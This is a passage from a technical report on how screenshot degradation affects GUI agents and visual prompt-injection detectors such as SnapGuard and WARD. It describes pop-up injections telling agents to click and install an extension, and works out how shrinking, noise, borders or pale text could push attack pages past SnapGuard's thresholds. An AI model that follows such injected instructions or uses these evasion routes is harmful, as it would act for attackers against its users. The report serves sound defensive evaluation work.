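The drop for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is about 46 tasks out of 369, too many to attribute to chance. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 4 tasks, which could easily be ordinary variation between runs. The general-purpose models completed so few tasks on clean screens that the benchmark is a poor measure of how well they handle small ones. A tight step limit probably also lowered the scores. The paper gives this limit as 10 steps in one place and 15 in another.

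*AgentHijack* claims in its abstract that even minor corruption can cause a substantial loss of performance, which holds for some of the corruptions. Pop-ups cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score to 10.28% and a locked screen to 10.48%, but 50 red stars lowered it by less than a percentage point and the subtitle by about one and a half. The paper's overall figure of 18.74% for this model includes the clean condition. The average over the nine corruptions alone is 18.13%.

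The pop-up result belongs with the attack studies because the pop-up is a visual prompt injection by this report's definition, although Sun and colleagues present it in their benchmark as an everyday disturbance. They took the design from earlier work on attacking agents, and the default pop-up contains an instruction to click at given coordinates to install a browser extension.

#### Clicks in the wrong coordinate system

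Misplaced clicks may have contributed to the drop at half size, along with lost detail. In their case notes, Sun and colleagues describe clicks that missed their targets. Their published algorithm for this corruption shrinks the screenshot but doesn't convert the agent's coordinates back to the full-size screen. If no other part of the software did the conversion, a click meant for the middle of the screen would have landed a quarter of the way across and down.

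*WebFovea* (2026), a study of web agents on live sites, documents a coordinate-scaling error. The model was working in a smaller image than the 1920×1080 page, but the software treated its coordinates as full-size ones. In the first full run, the agent made 1,312 clicks, and none fell to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. When the model correctly aimed at the word "Movie" at (287, 400) in the smaller image, the software clicked at (285, 396) on the real page, where the word was at about (383, 533). If a click misses, the agent may also then type text into the wrong field.

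An error like this probably doesn't explain all of the AgentHijack result. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still scored 11.69%, and few tasks that need a mouse would succeed if every click landed at half its intended coordinates. The published results don't separate misplaced clicks from unreadable text, and the two problems need different fixes.

### Training on corrupted screens

Sun and colleagues also tried to make UI-TARS-1.5-7B more robust through reinforcement learning. They used a version of group relative policy optimization, in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between the attempts. Here it made four attempts, each on a machine with a random visual disturbance. A success earned a reward of 1 and a failure 0, with a penalty for badly formatted output. The training algorithm then calculated an advantage for each attempt:

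A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. Four failures teach the model nothing, so in that case the software swaps one of them for a stored success.

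The full system added an "onlooker", a second copy of the trained model that summarises changes on the screen and checks for a locked screen or a lost connection before the task begins. Together, the training and the onlooker raised the score from 24.21% to 27.80% on clean screens, from 10.28% to 21.51% with pop-ups, and from 10.48% to 20.15% with a locked screen. On half-size screenshots, the score rose only from 11.69% to 12.53%.

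That gain of 0.84 points equals about three tasks. It is smaller than the gain on clean screens, so the improved agent lost 55% of its clean-screen score at half size, compared with 52% before the improvement. The agent improved overall but did not become more robust to small images. Even the larger gains may be partly due to familiarity with the benchmark, because the 128 training tasks came from it.

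Sun and colleagues don't explain why training helped so little with reduced resolution. One likely reason is that training can't restore letter strokes that resizing has averaged away, whereas it can teach a model to ignore a pop-up when the button the model needs is still in the image. But six-pixel letters are often still readable, so missing detail is probably only part of the explanation.

The model may also have learned little about small images from the reward. Each attempt on a half-size screenshot was scored against attempts on full-size ones and presumably failed more often. Each failure made the model less likely to repeat those clicks but did not indicate where it should have clicked. *GUI-Perturbed* offers some support for this explanation. In that study, adding altered screens to supervised training did not close the gaps, and a comparison of models at different training stages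 suggests that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct grounding improves spatial robustness more. The AgentHijack reward depended on finishing the task and on the output format, so a correct click in a failed attempt added nothing to the reward.

### Newer models under interface noise

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Six of its seven agents ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark has 207 tasks (172 on copies of real websites and 35 in Android apps) and 42 types of "noise". Each agent attempted each compatible task three times on a clean interface and three times on a noisy one, with at most 10 steps per attempt. A task counted as a success if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

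Every agent succeeded less often on noisy screens than on clean ones. The relative drop in success rate ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. The strongest agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. AppAgent fell from 40.0% to 8.6%, but it was tested on only 35 phone tasks, so this is a drop from 14 successes to 3.

Counting the best of three attempts makes agents look more robust than they would be for a user who runs each task once. Suppose noise halves an agent's chance of success on a single attempt, from 50% to 25%. If attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three falls by only about a third, from 87.5% to 57.8%.

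#### Separating blur from banners

Most of the noise in this benchmark leaves the screenshot itself in good condition. Wu and colleagues sort it into four categories:

- Temporal noise, such as slow loading, sudden redirects and incoming calls, removed 35.3% of clean successes.
- Logical noise, such as misleading or contradictory text, removed 26.7%.
- Behavioural noise, such as CAPTCHAs and menus that open on hover, removed 23.1%.
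- Visual noise removed 16.0%.

Even the visual category mixes noise that covers the page, such as cookie banners, autoplaying videos and full-screen promotions, with noise that makes the page harder to read, such as small or pale text, tight letter spacing, inverted colours, or blur combined with greyscale. When one page was embedded inside another, agents failed every task they had completed on the clean screen. Blur combined with greyscale had almost no effect, and neither did a washed-out night display. However, the 207 tasks are spread over 42 noise types, an average of about five each, so the small effect of blur is weak evidence that agents can tolerate it.

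The results for visual noise by agent also show how little of the damage may come from the pixels:

| Agent | What it receives | Clean successes lost under visual noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Messages and tool output, no image | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot with recognised text and icons | 12.5% |
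| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshot and element text | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot and element list | 62.5% |

OpenManus received no images in this set-up and still lost 6.2%, so its loss must come from changes to the page itself or from chance. Claude, which had only the screenshot, lost almost the same share. Access to page structure did not protect Browser-Use or AppAgent, both of which choose a listed element instead of a point on the screen. The agents differ in many other ways, and some samples are tiny. The figures for the two phone agents are consistent with AppAgent losing five of eight successes and Mobile-Agent-E losing one of eight.

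#### Unsafe actions and longer routes

Wu and colleagues also measured safety as the share of runs in which the agent avoided unsafe actions and their consequences. GPT-5.5 judged the runs against lists of unsafe actions that annotators had written for each task. In a pilot study, its safety verdicts matched human verdicts in 97.22% of cases. Noise lowered the safety score from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use, and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

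Some of the noise is designed to deceive the agent. For example, a false banner can lead to a page with a message that the agent has been hijacked, and reaching that page counts as unsafe. The breakdown by category covers only task success and changes of route, so we can't tell from it whether small text or blur contributed to the fall in safety.

Noise changed the steps agents took even when they still completed the task. The benchmark measures this change as the number of steps a judge would have to replace, delete or insert to turn the clean run into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean run. The average was 0.81 among pairs in which both runs succeeded. Two clean runs of the same agent would also differ somewhat, so noise doesn't explain all of the difference. Whatever the cause, longer routes mean more false alarms from an action guard that inspects every step.

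### Compressed, streamed and late screens

Zhao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues do not test JPEG compression or a remote-desktop codec. RealGUINoise streams its virtual desktop to a browser, but only so that people can inspect the runs. Gaussian blur is a poor substitute for compression, which can erase pale text while leaving black text beside it almost intact. Wu and colleagues compare their benchmark with 15 others. Besides AgentHijack, they class three as interactive tests of everyday disturbances: D-GARA and VenusBench-Mobile, which use Android, and StressWeb, which uses websites. They describe what these three test as anomalies, variations in the environment and interaction stress.

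The temporal noises in RealGUINoise do not test stale remote frames, which arrive late and show an old state of the screen. These noises change what is on the screen, and the screenshot shows the new state correctly.

Benchmarks may also avoid half-loaded pages by waiting after each action. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use systems, found that OSWorld's software pauses for two seconds after every action and then takes another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to obtain the screenshot. The pause is four times as long as the default in Anthropic's sample code. It accounts for most of the delay in each step, so developers who want a faster agent have a reason to shorten it. An agent that passed a test with the long pause could then receive screenshots of half-loaded pages, which the test never included.

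### Why task success does not measure a check

The AgentHijack onlooker is the closest thing to a visual safety check in these experiments. It can halt a task before it begins if it detects a locked screen or a lost connection. Sun and colleagues judge it by how many tasks the agent completes. A higher success rate suggests that the warnings help, but it doesn't measure how many faults the onlooker missed or how often it raised a false alarm on a working machine.

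Task success can even rank a broken attack detector above a working one. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 harmless tasks on half-size screenshots. A working detector that wrongly blocks 5 of the 100 tasks might reduce this to 57, while a broken detector that never flags anything leaves it at 60. On 100 malicious screens, the working detector might catch 80 and the broken one would catch none, but a benchmark of harmless tasks does not include such screens.

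A failed task is also different from a missed attack. If neither the agent nor the check can read an injected instruction, no harm follows, but the check has still missed it, and an agent with a sharper copy of the screen might obey it. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish robustness from safety, noting that an agent can finish a task through unsafe shortcuts or fail to finish it but remain safe. Both can also decline together, as when noise lowered AppAgent's task success and safety score.

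Acting on a screen and checking it also require different kinds of reading. A grounding model receives a description of its target and can often find it by position, shape and colour. This may be how UGround still located 94.48% of phone text under the pixel cap. A detector has no description of the attack, so it may have to read every line on the screen, including small print the agent never needs.

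## A detector built on image statistics and text recognition

SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues published in April 2026, checks a screenshot without using a large model to read the whole page. It combines one statistic computed from the pixels with a search for phrases that tell an agent to act. Both are simple enough that one can calculate how blur, shrinking or noise changes their results.

### The gradient statistic

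The first branch measures how unevenly brightness changes across the image. It converts the screenshot to grey and computes a gradient at every pixel, which is a pair of numbers for how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically. The length of that pair, the gradient magnitude, is zero inside a flat area and large at the edge of a letter. SnapGuard takes the variance of the magnitudes over the whole image:

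φ(x) = mean(‖∇x‖²) − (mean ‖∇x‖)²,

where x is the screenshot and ∇x its gradient. A page that mixes sharp text and photographs with empty space has a high φ, and a mostly uniform page has a low one. Du and colleagues argue that injected content tends to smooth out local variation, so the detector flags pages where φ is low. They set the threshold at 4,450, the value at which φ alone flags 5% of harmless images. Their two harmless examples have φ values of 17,360 and 16,822, and their two malicious ones have 457 and 2,672.

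φ does not depend on the meaning of the page's text. A blank white page has a φ of zero, so the rule flags it. An agent that takes a screenshot right after clicking a link may capture a blank page while the new one loads.

The independent test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that φ mostly detects plainness. SnapGuard cut the success rate of their fixed pop-ups against a screenshot-only agent from 92.0% to 24.3%, the largest reduction of any defence they tried. Nearly all the alarms came from φ. The detector usually let the agent click through to the attacker's sign-in or permission page, then flagged that page because it had so little on it, but a genuine sign-in page can be just as bare. The harmless pages in the test were the home pages of ten websites, each with and without a cookie banner, so the absence of false alarms on them is little evidence of how the detector treats plain pages.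 Attackers who knew the detector raised the success rate back to 78.3%.

### The text search

The second branch extracts text from the screenshot with Tesseract, an open-source optical character recognition (OCR) program. It runs Tesseract twice, once on the original screenshot and once on a copy with the near-white areas inverted. In the copy, every pixel with a grey level above 240 (on a scale where 255 is white) is changed to 255 minus its value.

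Suppose an attacker writes in pale grey, level 235, on a white page. The white background becomes 0, or black, while the text stays at 235 because it is below the cut-off. This raises the contrast from 20 levels to 235. Ordinary black text disappears from this version because its background is now black too, so the detector needs both readings. The method does not help with even paler text. Letters at level 245 become 10 on a background of 0, so the contrast is still only 10 levels.

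SnapGuard merges the text from both readings and searches it for four kinds of cue: prompts to click or interact, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and instructions to override the user's task. The search uses fixed patterns instead of a language model, so a developer can trace an alarm to the phrase that caused it. Reading the text takes 1.788 of the 1.810 seconds the detector needs per image.

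### Results on clean images

Du and colleagues tested the detector on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images from a public benchmark. The systems they compared it with included GPT-4o, a 2024 model that they prompted to look for attacks.

| Attack | How it reaches the agent | SnapGuard detection rate | GPT-4o detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Hidden page elements carrying commands | 0.80 | 0.80 |
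| WebInject | Tiny pixel changes across the rendered page | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Pop-up | Malicious dialog windows | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| WASP | Instructions in ordinary-looking posts | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| VWA-emb | Altered product images, supplied on their own | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| VWA-shot | Altered images within a full screenshot | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| VPI-BU | VPI-Bench cases for browser-use agents | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| VPI-CU | VPI-Bench cases for computer-use agents | 0.81 | 0.93 |
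| Average | | 0.66 | 0.55 |

SnapGuard had an average false-alarm rate of 0.09 and an F1 score of 0.75. GPT-4o raised no false alarms and had an F1 of 0.71, but it took 14.5 seconds per image. SnapGuard's higher F1 comes from the attacks that alter pixels. On the five attacks that put an instruction into the page, GPT-4o's detection rate was at least as high as SnapGuard's.

The false-positive rate of 0.09 is the average of 0.04 on separate images and 0.14 on screenshots. Only the screenshot rate is relevant to a computer-use agent. The detector did no better than chance on the VWA-shot attack, flagging 13% of the attacked screenshots and 14% of the harmless ones.

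Removing parts of the detector shows what each one contributes:

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Without φ | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Without the inverted reading | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, a small language model, in place of the phrase search | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Removing φ lowers both rates, which is consistent with a rule that lets either branch raise the alarm. If the detector uses this rule, φ alone catches at most 37% of attacks, because the version in the last row, which still includes φ, catches 37%.

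The F1 scores in this table are unreliable, so the detection and false-alarm rates are a better guide. The last row has an F1 of 0.56, but with a detection rate of 0.37, F1 can't exceed 0.54 even if there are no false alarms. Du and colleagues may have weighted the attacks differently for F1, or the table may contain an error.

### How degradation moves φ

Du and colleagues don't calculate how image changes affect φ, so the figures below are original calculations from their formula. The results depend on the gradient operator, the small grid of weights used to compute a gradient from neighbouring pixels. The main text of the paper doesn't specify an operator, so these calculations use the common 3×3 Sobel operator.

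The published examples at least rule out NumPy's standard gradient function. It takes half the difference between the pixels on either side, so on a grey image the magnitude can't exceed about 180, except at the outermost pixels. A quantity between 0 and M has a variance of at most M²/4, which here is about 8,100, and the harmless page has a variance of 16,822. Sobel gradients can reach about 1,140, which allows a variance that high. Anyone who deploys the detector should still check which operator the released code uses, since one other than Sobel would change every number below that involves noise.

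#### Dimming and blur

If every gradient shrinks to a fraction c of its size, φ shrinks to c² of its value, whatever the operator. The harmless page at 16,822 therefore drops below the threshold when

c = √(4,450 / 16,822) ≈ 0.51.

Many sites darken the page behind a dialog with a half-transparent black layer, which halves every pixel value and therefore every gradient. Ignoring the dialog itself, the page's φ would fall to about 4,200, and SnapGuard would flag the page.

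Blur shrinks the gradients of thin strokes most, because they have light pixels on both sides. The table shows how several changes affect isolated lines and edges. It also shows the result of applying each factor to one harmless and one injected page from the paper, as if the page consisted only of that kind of detail.

| Change | Effect on φ | Harmless page, 16,822 | Injected page, 2,672 |
|---|---|---|---|
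| Brightness halved | × 0.25 | 4,200 | 670 |
| Gaussian blur of 1 pixel, one-pixel strokes | × 0.18 | 3,000 | 480 |
| Gaussian blur of 1 pixel, edges of large shapes | × 0.49 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Half size, one-pixel strokes | × 0.5 | 8,400 | 1,300 |
| Half size, edges of large shapes | up to × 2 | 33,600 | 5,300 |

Real pages contain both kinds of detail, so their values would fall between those in the rows. A page made mostly of small text is the most likely to cause a false alarm under blur. This is likely to happen in the coarse first frame of a remote-desktop stream.

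#### Shrinking and borders

Shrinking an image can raise or lower φ. At half size, each edge takes up twice the share of pixels in its row. Large shapes keep their contrast, so φ can double, although it rises less when an edge falls in the middle of a new pixel. Averaging halves the contrast of a one-pixel stroke, which cuts its squared gradient to a quarter. With the doubled share, the stroke's contribution to φ falls to half. In text, neighbouring strokes also merge, which lowers φ further.

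Du and colleagues describe their malicious examples as having a few rigid edges and little else. The last row of the table is worrying for security because it suggests that such a page, shrunk to half size, could rise from 2,672 to about 5,300 and escape the threshold. The right threshold depends on image size, so a developer who changes the screenshot size to save money would have to choose it again.

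Blank borders have an effect too. If a uniform border takes up a share b of the image, and μ is the mean gradient magnitude before the border, then

φ_new = (1 − b)φ + b(1 − b)μ².

A remote desktop with 4:3 proportions in a 16:9 window leaves a quarter of the image as blank bars. On a page with μ = 30, the bars would lower φ from 5,500 to about 4,300, and SnapGuard would flag the page although its text is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in tests of agents that also receive page structure, where uniform borders in the screenshots pushed most attack pages below the threshold before the agent had clicked anything. These borders partly explain SnapGuard's low attack success rate of 15.9% in those tests.

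JPEG compression probably changes φ much less. Because φ depends on squared gradients, a black line on white contributes about 160 times as much as a line 20 levels darker than its background. Compression erases faint lines first, so it can remove an instruction that the text search needs while barely changing φ.

#### Noise

Random noise has the opposite effect from blur, because it adds gradients where there were none. Take a flat grey page and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. The squared weights of a Sobel filter add up to 12, so the horizontal and vertical gradients each have a variance of 12σ². The magnitude of two such independent gradients follows a Rayleigh distribution, and its variance is

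φ = (2 − π/2) · 12σ² ≈ 5.15σ².

This value passes 4,450 when σ is about 29. Above that noise level, even a featureless page counts as complex enough to be safe, and the first branch stops raising alarms. The injected page, at 2,672, already has some edges, so it passes 4,450 with less noise, at a σ of roughly 20.

The result assumes that the noise is added after the conversion to grey and that no pixel value is clipped at 0 or 255. If the noise is added to the red, green and blue channels separately, the conversion averages some of it away and the critical σ rises to about 44. On a white page, clipping removes the half of the noise that would push pixels above 255, and the critical σ for noise added in grey is around 50.

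On a page with strong edges, weak noise can instead lower φ by about a tenth, because it raises the gradient in the flat areas and narrows the gap between flat and sharp regions. Some pages just above the threshold would then fall below it.

### How degradation affects the text search

#### Small letters

Tesseract works best with letters much larger than those on most screens. According to its official documentation, as quoted in EasyRPA's *Evaluating and Enhancing Image Quality for OCR*, accuracy drops for text below 10 points at 300 dots per inch, and drops rapidly below 8 points. At that resolution, a lower-case x in 10-point text is typically about 20 pixels high. SDSU's *Using Tesseract* gives a similar range of 20 to 30 pixels, with the thinnest strokes 2 pixels wide. In common screen fonts, the 12-pixel capital from earlier sections corresponds to a lower-case x about 9 pixels high,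 which is less than half the recommended size before any shrinking.

Manley (2014), in *Improving OCR accuracy*, traced misreadings in a screen-testing tool to this mismatch between screens and the scanned print that Tesseract was designed for. Adjusting for the mismatch cut the errors to one twelfth, so developers can fix some of the weakness by changing how they prepare the image.

For text recognition, the size of the letters in pixels matters more than the nominal resolution of the image. Dotkom's *Optimal image resolution (dpi/ppi) for Tesseract 4.0.0 and eng.traineddata?* (2018) tested Tesseract on more than 2 million characters in six fonts and found that capital-letter height in pixels best predicted errors. ccoderun.ca's *Tesseract and Image Dimensions* (2022) found that letter size also matters more than JPEG quality. In that test, Tesseract found no text at 6 points and misread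 "Freedoms" as "Freedens" at 8 points. These are informal tests of older versions, but they agree with the official guidance.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a study of answering questions from documents, includes a more recent experiment that comes closer to a degraded screen. The researchers turned clean pages into greyscale JPEG images at 72 dots per inch. At that resolution, a capital in 12-point type is about 8 or 9 pixels tall, close to the 8 pixels left of the 12-pixel letter after a 4K screenshot shrinks to fit current Claude models. With Tesseract as the reader, the score for correct answers fell from 0.825 to 0.244. The score for citing the right evidence fell to zero because Tesseract garbled the short codes that identified each passage. The researchers also added a diagonal stamp and a running header to the pages, which may account for some of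 the loss. On the real scans that the experiment imitated, the answer score was lower still, at 17.6%.

Garbled characters are a serious problem for a detector that matches phrases. The phrase "click the link below" has 20 characters, including spaces. If Tesseract misreads 2% of characters independently, it reads the whole phrase correctly 67% of the time. At 10%, it does so only 12% of the time. Patterns that match only part of a phrase would fail less often, and a long injection gives the detector several chances to find a match, so a short instruction in small print is the hardest case.

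#### The cut-off at 240

The inverted reading has its own weakness, because the rule changes abruptly at 240. Neighbouring pixels with values of 240 and 241 look the same to a person, but after inversion their values are 240 and 14. Any process that shifts near-white pixels by a few levels can therefore create or destroy contrast in the second version.

Shrinking can undo the benefit for pale text. If the attacker's letters, at level 235 on white, have strokes one pixel wide, then after scaling to 0.67 of the original size by area averaging, a stroke covers at most 67% of a new pixel and lightens to about 242. That is above the cut-off, so the detector inverts the stroke along with the background. The contrast in the second version drops from 235 levels to 13, although the original and shrunken screenshots look much alike.

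Ringing from JPEG compression adds ripples of a few levels around letters. If the page background is only just above the cut-off, such as a light grey at 243, the ripples take some of its pixels below 240, and the inversion turns these into bright specks beside the dark background. Tesseract may read the specks as parts of letters. Noise creates specks even on a pure white background, where σ = 10 takes about one pixel in 15 to 240 or below.

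A remote display can also disable the second reading. Video often stores white as level 235, and the viewer's software is supposed to stretch it back to 255. If mismatched settings prevent that step, no pixel on the page exceeds 240, so the inverted version is identical to the original and the detector reads the same image twice. In the published results, losing the inverted reading lowers detection from 0.66 to 0.57.

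Even when the inversion works, it produces light letters on a dark background. A contributor to an online discussion, *Trouble extracting date and time from image*, warns against giving Tesseract such images. Tesseract often seems to read them correctly, but the overall quality of the text is lower because the program first converts the image to pure black and white using a method suited to dark text on a light page.

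#### Stronger readers

Du and colleagues tried replacing Tesseract with a modern vision model and gained almost nothing on clean images. With Qwen3-VL or GPT-4o reading the text, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.76, while the time per image rose from about 2 seconds to 16. With LLaVA-1.5, an older model built for general image understanding, F1 fell to 0.46.

A stronger OCR model may be more worthwhile on degraded images, which this comparison didn't include. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for several current OCR models on 1,475 document pages, each in a clean and a digitally degraded version. DeepSeek-OCR 2 fell from 55.5 to 49.4 and Xiaomi-OCR-0 from 79.5 to 75.8. These losses are modest next to Tesseract's collapse at 72 dots per inch, although the tests used different pages and kinds of damage, and the scores cover formulas and tables as well as text. Speed would still be an obstacle,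 since DeepSeek-OCR 2 averaged 79 seconds per screenshot when Du and colleagues ran it.

### The noise test

Du and colleagues cite compression, rescaling, low-resolution interfaces and remote desktops as reasons to test robustness. Their test adds Gaussian noise to the screenshots at increasing strength and includes none of those four conditions. SnapGuard's F1 rose slightly under moderate noise and stayed at about 0.8 under strong noise, and Du and colleagues conclude that the detector is stable "under realistic visual perturbations".

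Noise is a poor substitute for the conditions that Du and colleagues list, because it adds fine variation to an image, while blur, shrinking and the coarse frames of a remote display remove it. For φ, the main risk from strong noise is missed attacks, and the main risk from blur is false alarms. The paper suggests that SnapGuard benefits when fine detail disappears, but that explanation would fit a blur test better than a noise test.

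Text recognition shows the same difference. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested ten systems on the script used for Hindi. DeepSeek-OCR had a character error rate of 3.58% on clean text and 3.43% with noise, but 51.9% at low resolution and 111.8% with blur. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented characters count as errors.) Testing it only with noise would have made it look robust. The error rates of EasyOCR and the Qwen models hardly changed under any of these conditions.

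*DenTab* (2026), which measures how well models recover the structure of tables in dental estimates, also found that blur and heavy shrinking did the most damage. The models largely tolerated noise, and JPEG quality settings from 30 to 90 made little difference. Compression can matter more on other tasks. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested models on identifying fonts. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower on clean images and stayed between 46% and 53% across all conditions. Neither task is the same as finding an injected instruction, but both results suggest that testing with noise alone is a poor substitute for testing with other kinds of degradation.

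A useful test would also separate prominent text from small print, because degradation affects them very differently. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) does this for questions about blurred and downscaled images, separating questions that depend on headings from those that depend on fine detail. The equivalent test for a detector would separate large pop-ups from short instructions in small type.

#### What an F1 of 0.8 can hide

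The noise test reports only F1, which combines two errors that matter in different ways. The F1 scores in the main results fit a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless images, where

F1 = 2D / (1 + D + A),

with D as the detection rate and A as the false-alarm rate. An F1 of 0.8 could then mean that the detector catches 67% of attacks with no false alarms, or 80% of attacks with 20% false alarms. It could also mean that the detector catches every attack and flags half of all harmless pages. A user would find the last of these unusable.

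The problem is worse if Du and colleagues pooled all their images for this test. Because 2,185 of the 3,133 images are malicious, a detector that flags every one would have an F1 of 0.82. A slight rise in F1 under noise could therefore come from the detector starting to flag almost everything.

The opposite failure is harder to reconcile with the published result, because an F1 of 0.8 requires a detection rate of at least 67%. If the noise were strong enough to switch off φ, only the text search would remain, and its detection rate on clean images is 49%. Either the noise was too weak to switch off φ, the code computes φ differently from the assumptions above, or the noise made the text search flag more pages. Detection and false-alarm rates at each noise level would show which explanation is correct.

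*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) accidentally includes a real example of a detector that flags everything. It compares its own method with a version of SnapGuard rebuilt from two other statistics, Laplacian variance and total variation, which raises an alarm when the values are high, whereas Du and colleagues use φ and raise an alarm when it is low. The rebuilt version flagged all 2,000 malicious images and all 1,072 harmless ones, 1,000 of which were photographs of yoga poses. This result doesn't measure how often the published detector raises false alarms on web pages, but the rebuilt version still has an F1 of 0.79, calculated from its 65.1% precision and 100% detection rate.

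## Guards that use vision models, and checks on the click target

SnapGuard looks for smooth images and suspicious phrases without interpreting the page. A guard that uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can interpret the page and may recognise an attack that uses none of the expected phrases. Other guards check whether the agent's next action fits the user's task, or check what is on the screen at the point the agent proposes to click. Shrinking and compressing the screenshot affect these designs differently. Click checks depend as much on how recent the screenshot is as on how sharp it is.

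### Asking a vision-language model

The simplest version sends a screenshot to a general-purpose model and asks whether it contains a malicious instruction. A trained guard does the same job with a smaller model. The one in *WARD* has 0.8 or 2 billion parameters and works like this:

1. It receives the user's task, the screenshot, and the page's text with its HTML tag names.
2. It writes a short explanation and names the attacker's apparent goal.
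3. It gives a verdict and says whether the injected text is in the HTML, the screenshot or both.

The training set has 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones also contain inserted pop-ups, banners or messages, so the model can't do well by treating every pop-up as an attack.

In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) use similar inputs and run the guard while the agent is still choosing its action. If the guard flags a problem, the software prompts the user for approval and ends the task if the user refuses. They trained the guard on web pages written by GPT-5, with unrelated instructions inserted at random positions.

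*WARD* compares both guards with prompted general models. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from its precision and recall figures:

| Guard | Detection rate, WARD's test set | False-alarm rate, same set | Detection rate, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-0.8B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 100% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 85.2% | 1.3% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 96.5% | 3.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 92.1% | 5.1% | 85.0% |
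| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 97.4% | 16.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-0.8B, prompted | 73.7% | 36.9% | 67.7% |

WARD has an advantage on its own test set because the same process generated the training and test attacks, although on different websites. VPI-Bench is a fairer comparison, but this version has no harmless pages. WARD-0.8B raised false alarms on 0.26% of 7,605 steps from harmless web tasks. At that rate, it would interrupt about 5% of 20-step tasks if errors were independent.

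Chen and colleagues report 87.6% for WebAgentGuard-8B on VPI-Bench, about 9 points higher than *WARD* reports for the same guard. Differences in how the two teams prepared the inputs may explain the gap. If so, a guard may not match its published score in a new deployment, even with clean screenshots.

#### What a smaller copy would do

WARD's developers kept screenshots at their original resolution in both training and evaluation, so the scores apply to full-size images. Its performance on smaller ones has to be inferred from its design. When small print becomes illegible, the guard can still find an instruction that is also in the HTML. It can't do this when the text appears only in the image, or when the agent works through a remote-desktop window that supplies no HTML.

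In one experiment, WARD received text without any screenshot, and attackers succeeded on only about 3% of samples, which shows that the guard can work without an image. A blurred image may be worse than a missing one, because the model can misread it and base its decision on the misreading.

Chen and colleagues describe failures in which their guard detected the injected instruction, lost track of it while reasoning, and returned a verdict of harmless. A guard would probably be even more likely to dismiss an instruction if JPEG compression had smeared half its letters.

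### Classifying an image embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. A small classifier can then learn which lists belong to attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, built one from CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used image encoder. The classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where z is the embedding and w and b are learned weights, and it flags the image if p exceeds 0.93.

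The standard preprocessing for this encoder shrinks the shorter side of the image to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. A 1280×720 screenshot is resized to 398×224, and the crop then removes 44% of its width. A 12-pixel letter becomes less than 4 pixels tall, and a pop-up near the left or right edge may disappear entirely.

If Liu, Wang and colleagues used this standard preparation, shrinking the screenshot beforehand would hardly change the result, because a full-HD screenshot and a half-size copy produce nearly the same 224-pixel square. This stability would have no security value, since the classifier caught only 2.9% of the attack images. It did poorly partly because it was trained on ordinary photographs and general adversarial images rather than web pages. Retraining it on one web attack helped it detect that attack and sometimes others, but one retrained version flagged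 20% of harmless screenshots.

### Altering the image and comparing the answers

JailGuard, a method from 2023, detects attacks by measuring how much a vision-language model's answers differ across several altered copies of an image. Many adversarial perturbations work only on the exact pixels they were computed for, so a small alteration can change the model's answer. For an ordinary image, the answers should stay much the same.

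In WAInjectBench, the question was "Describe this image." and the measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i).

The detector raised an alarm when the divergence passed 0.025, so small changes in the answers were enough to trigger it. For a choice between two outcomes, a shift from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.020, just below the threshold, and a shift from 50/50 to 62/38 gives 0.030.

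This method is poorly suited to visible injections because a large pop-up stays readable in every copy. The descriptions therefore agree, and the detector passes the screenshot. JailGuard flagged between 3.5% and 8.3% of the attacked screenshots, depending on the attack, and 5.0% of the harmless ones, so its performance was close to chance.

If an image is degraded before JailGuard checks it, the model may read barely legible text differently in each copy, which would cause false alarms on harmless pages. Compression may also erase a perturbation before JailGuard receives the image. The answers would then agree, and JailGuard would miss an attack that may still work on an agent that receives the original image.

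### What WAInjectBench found

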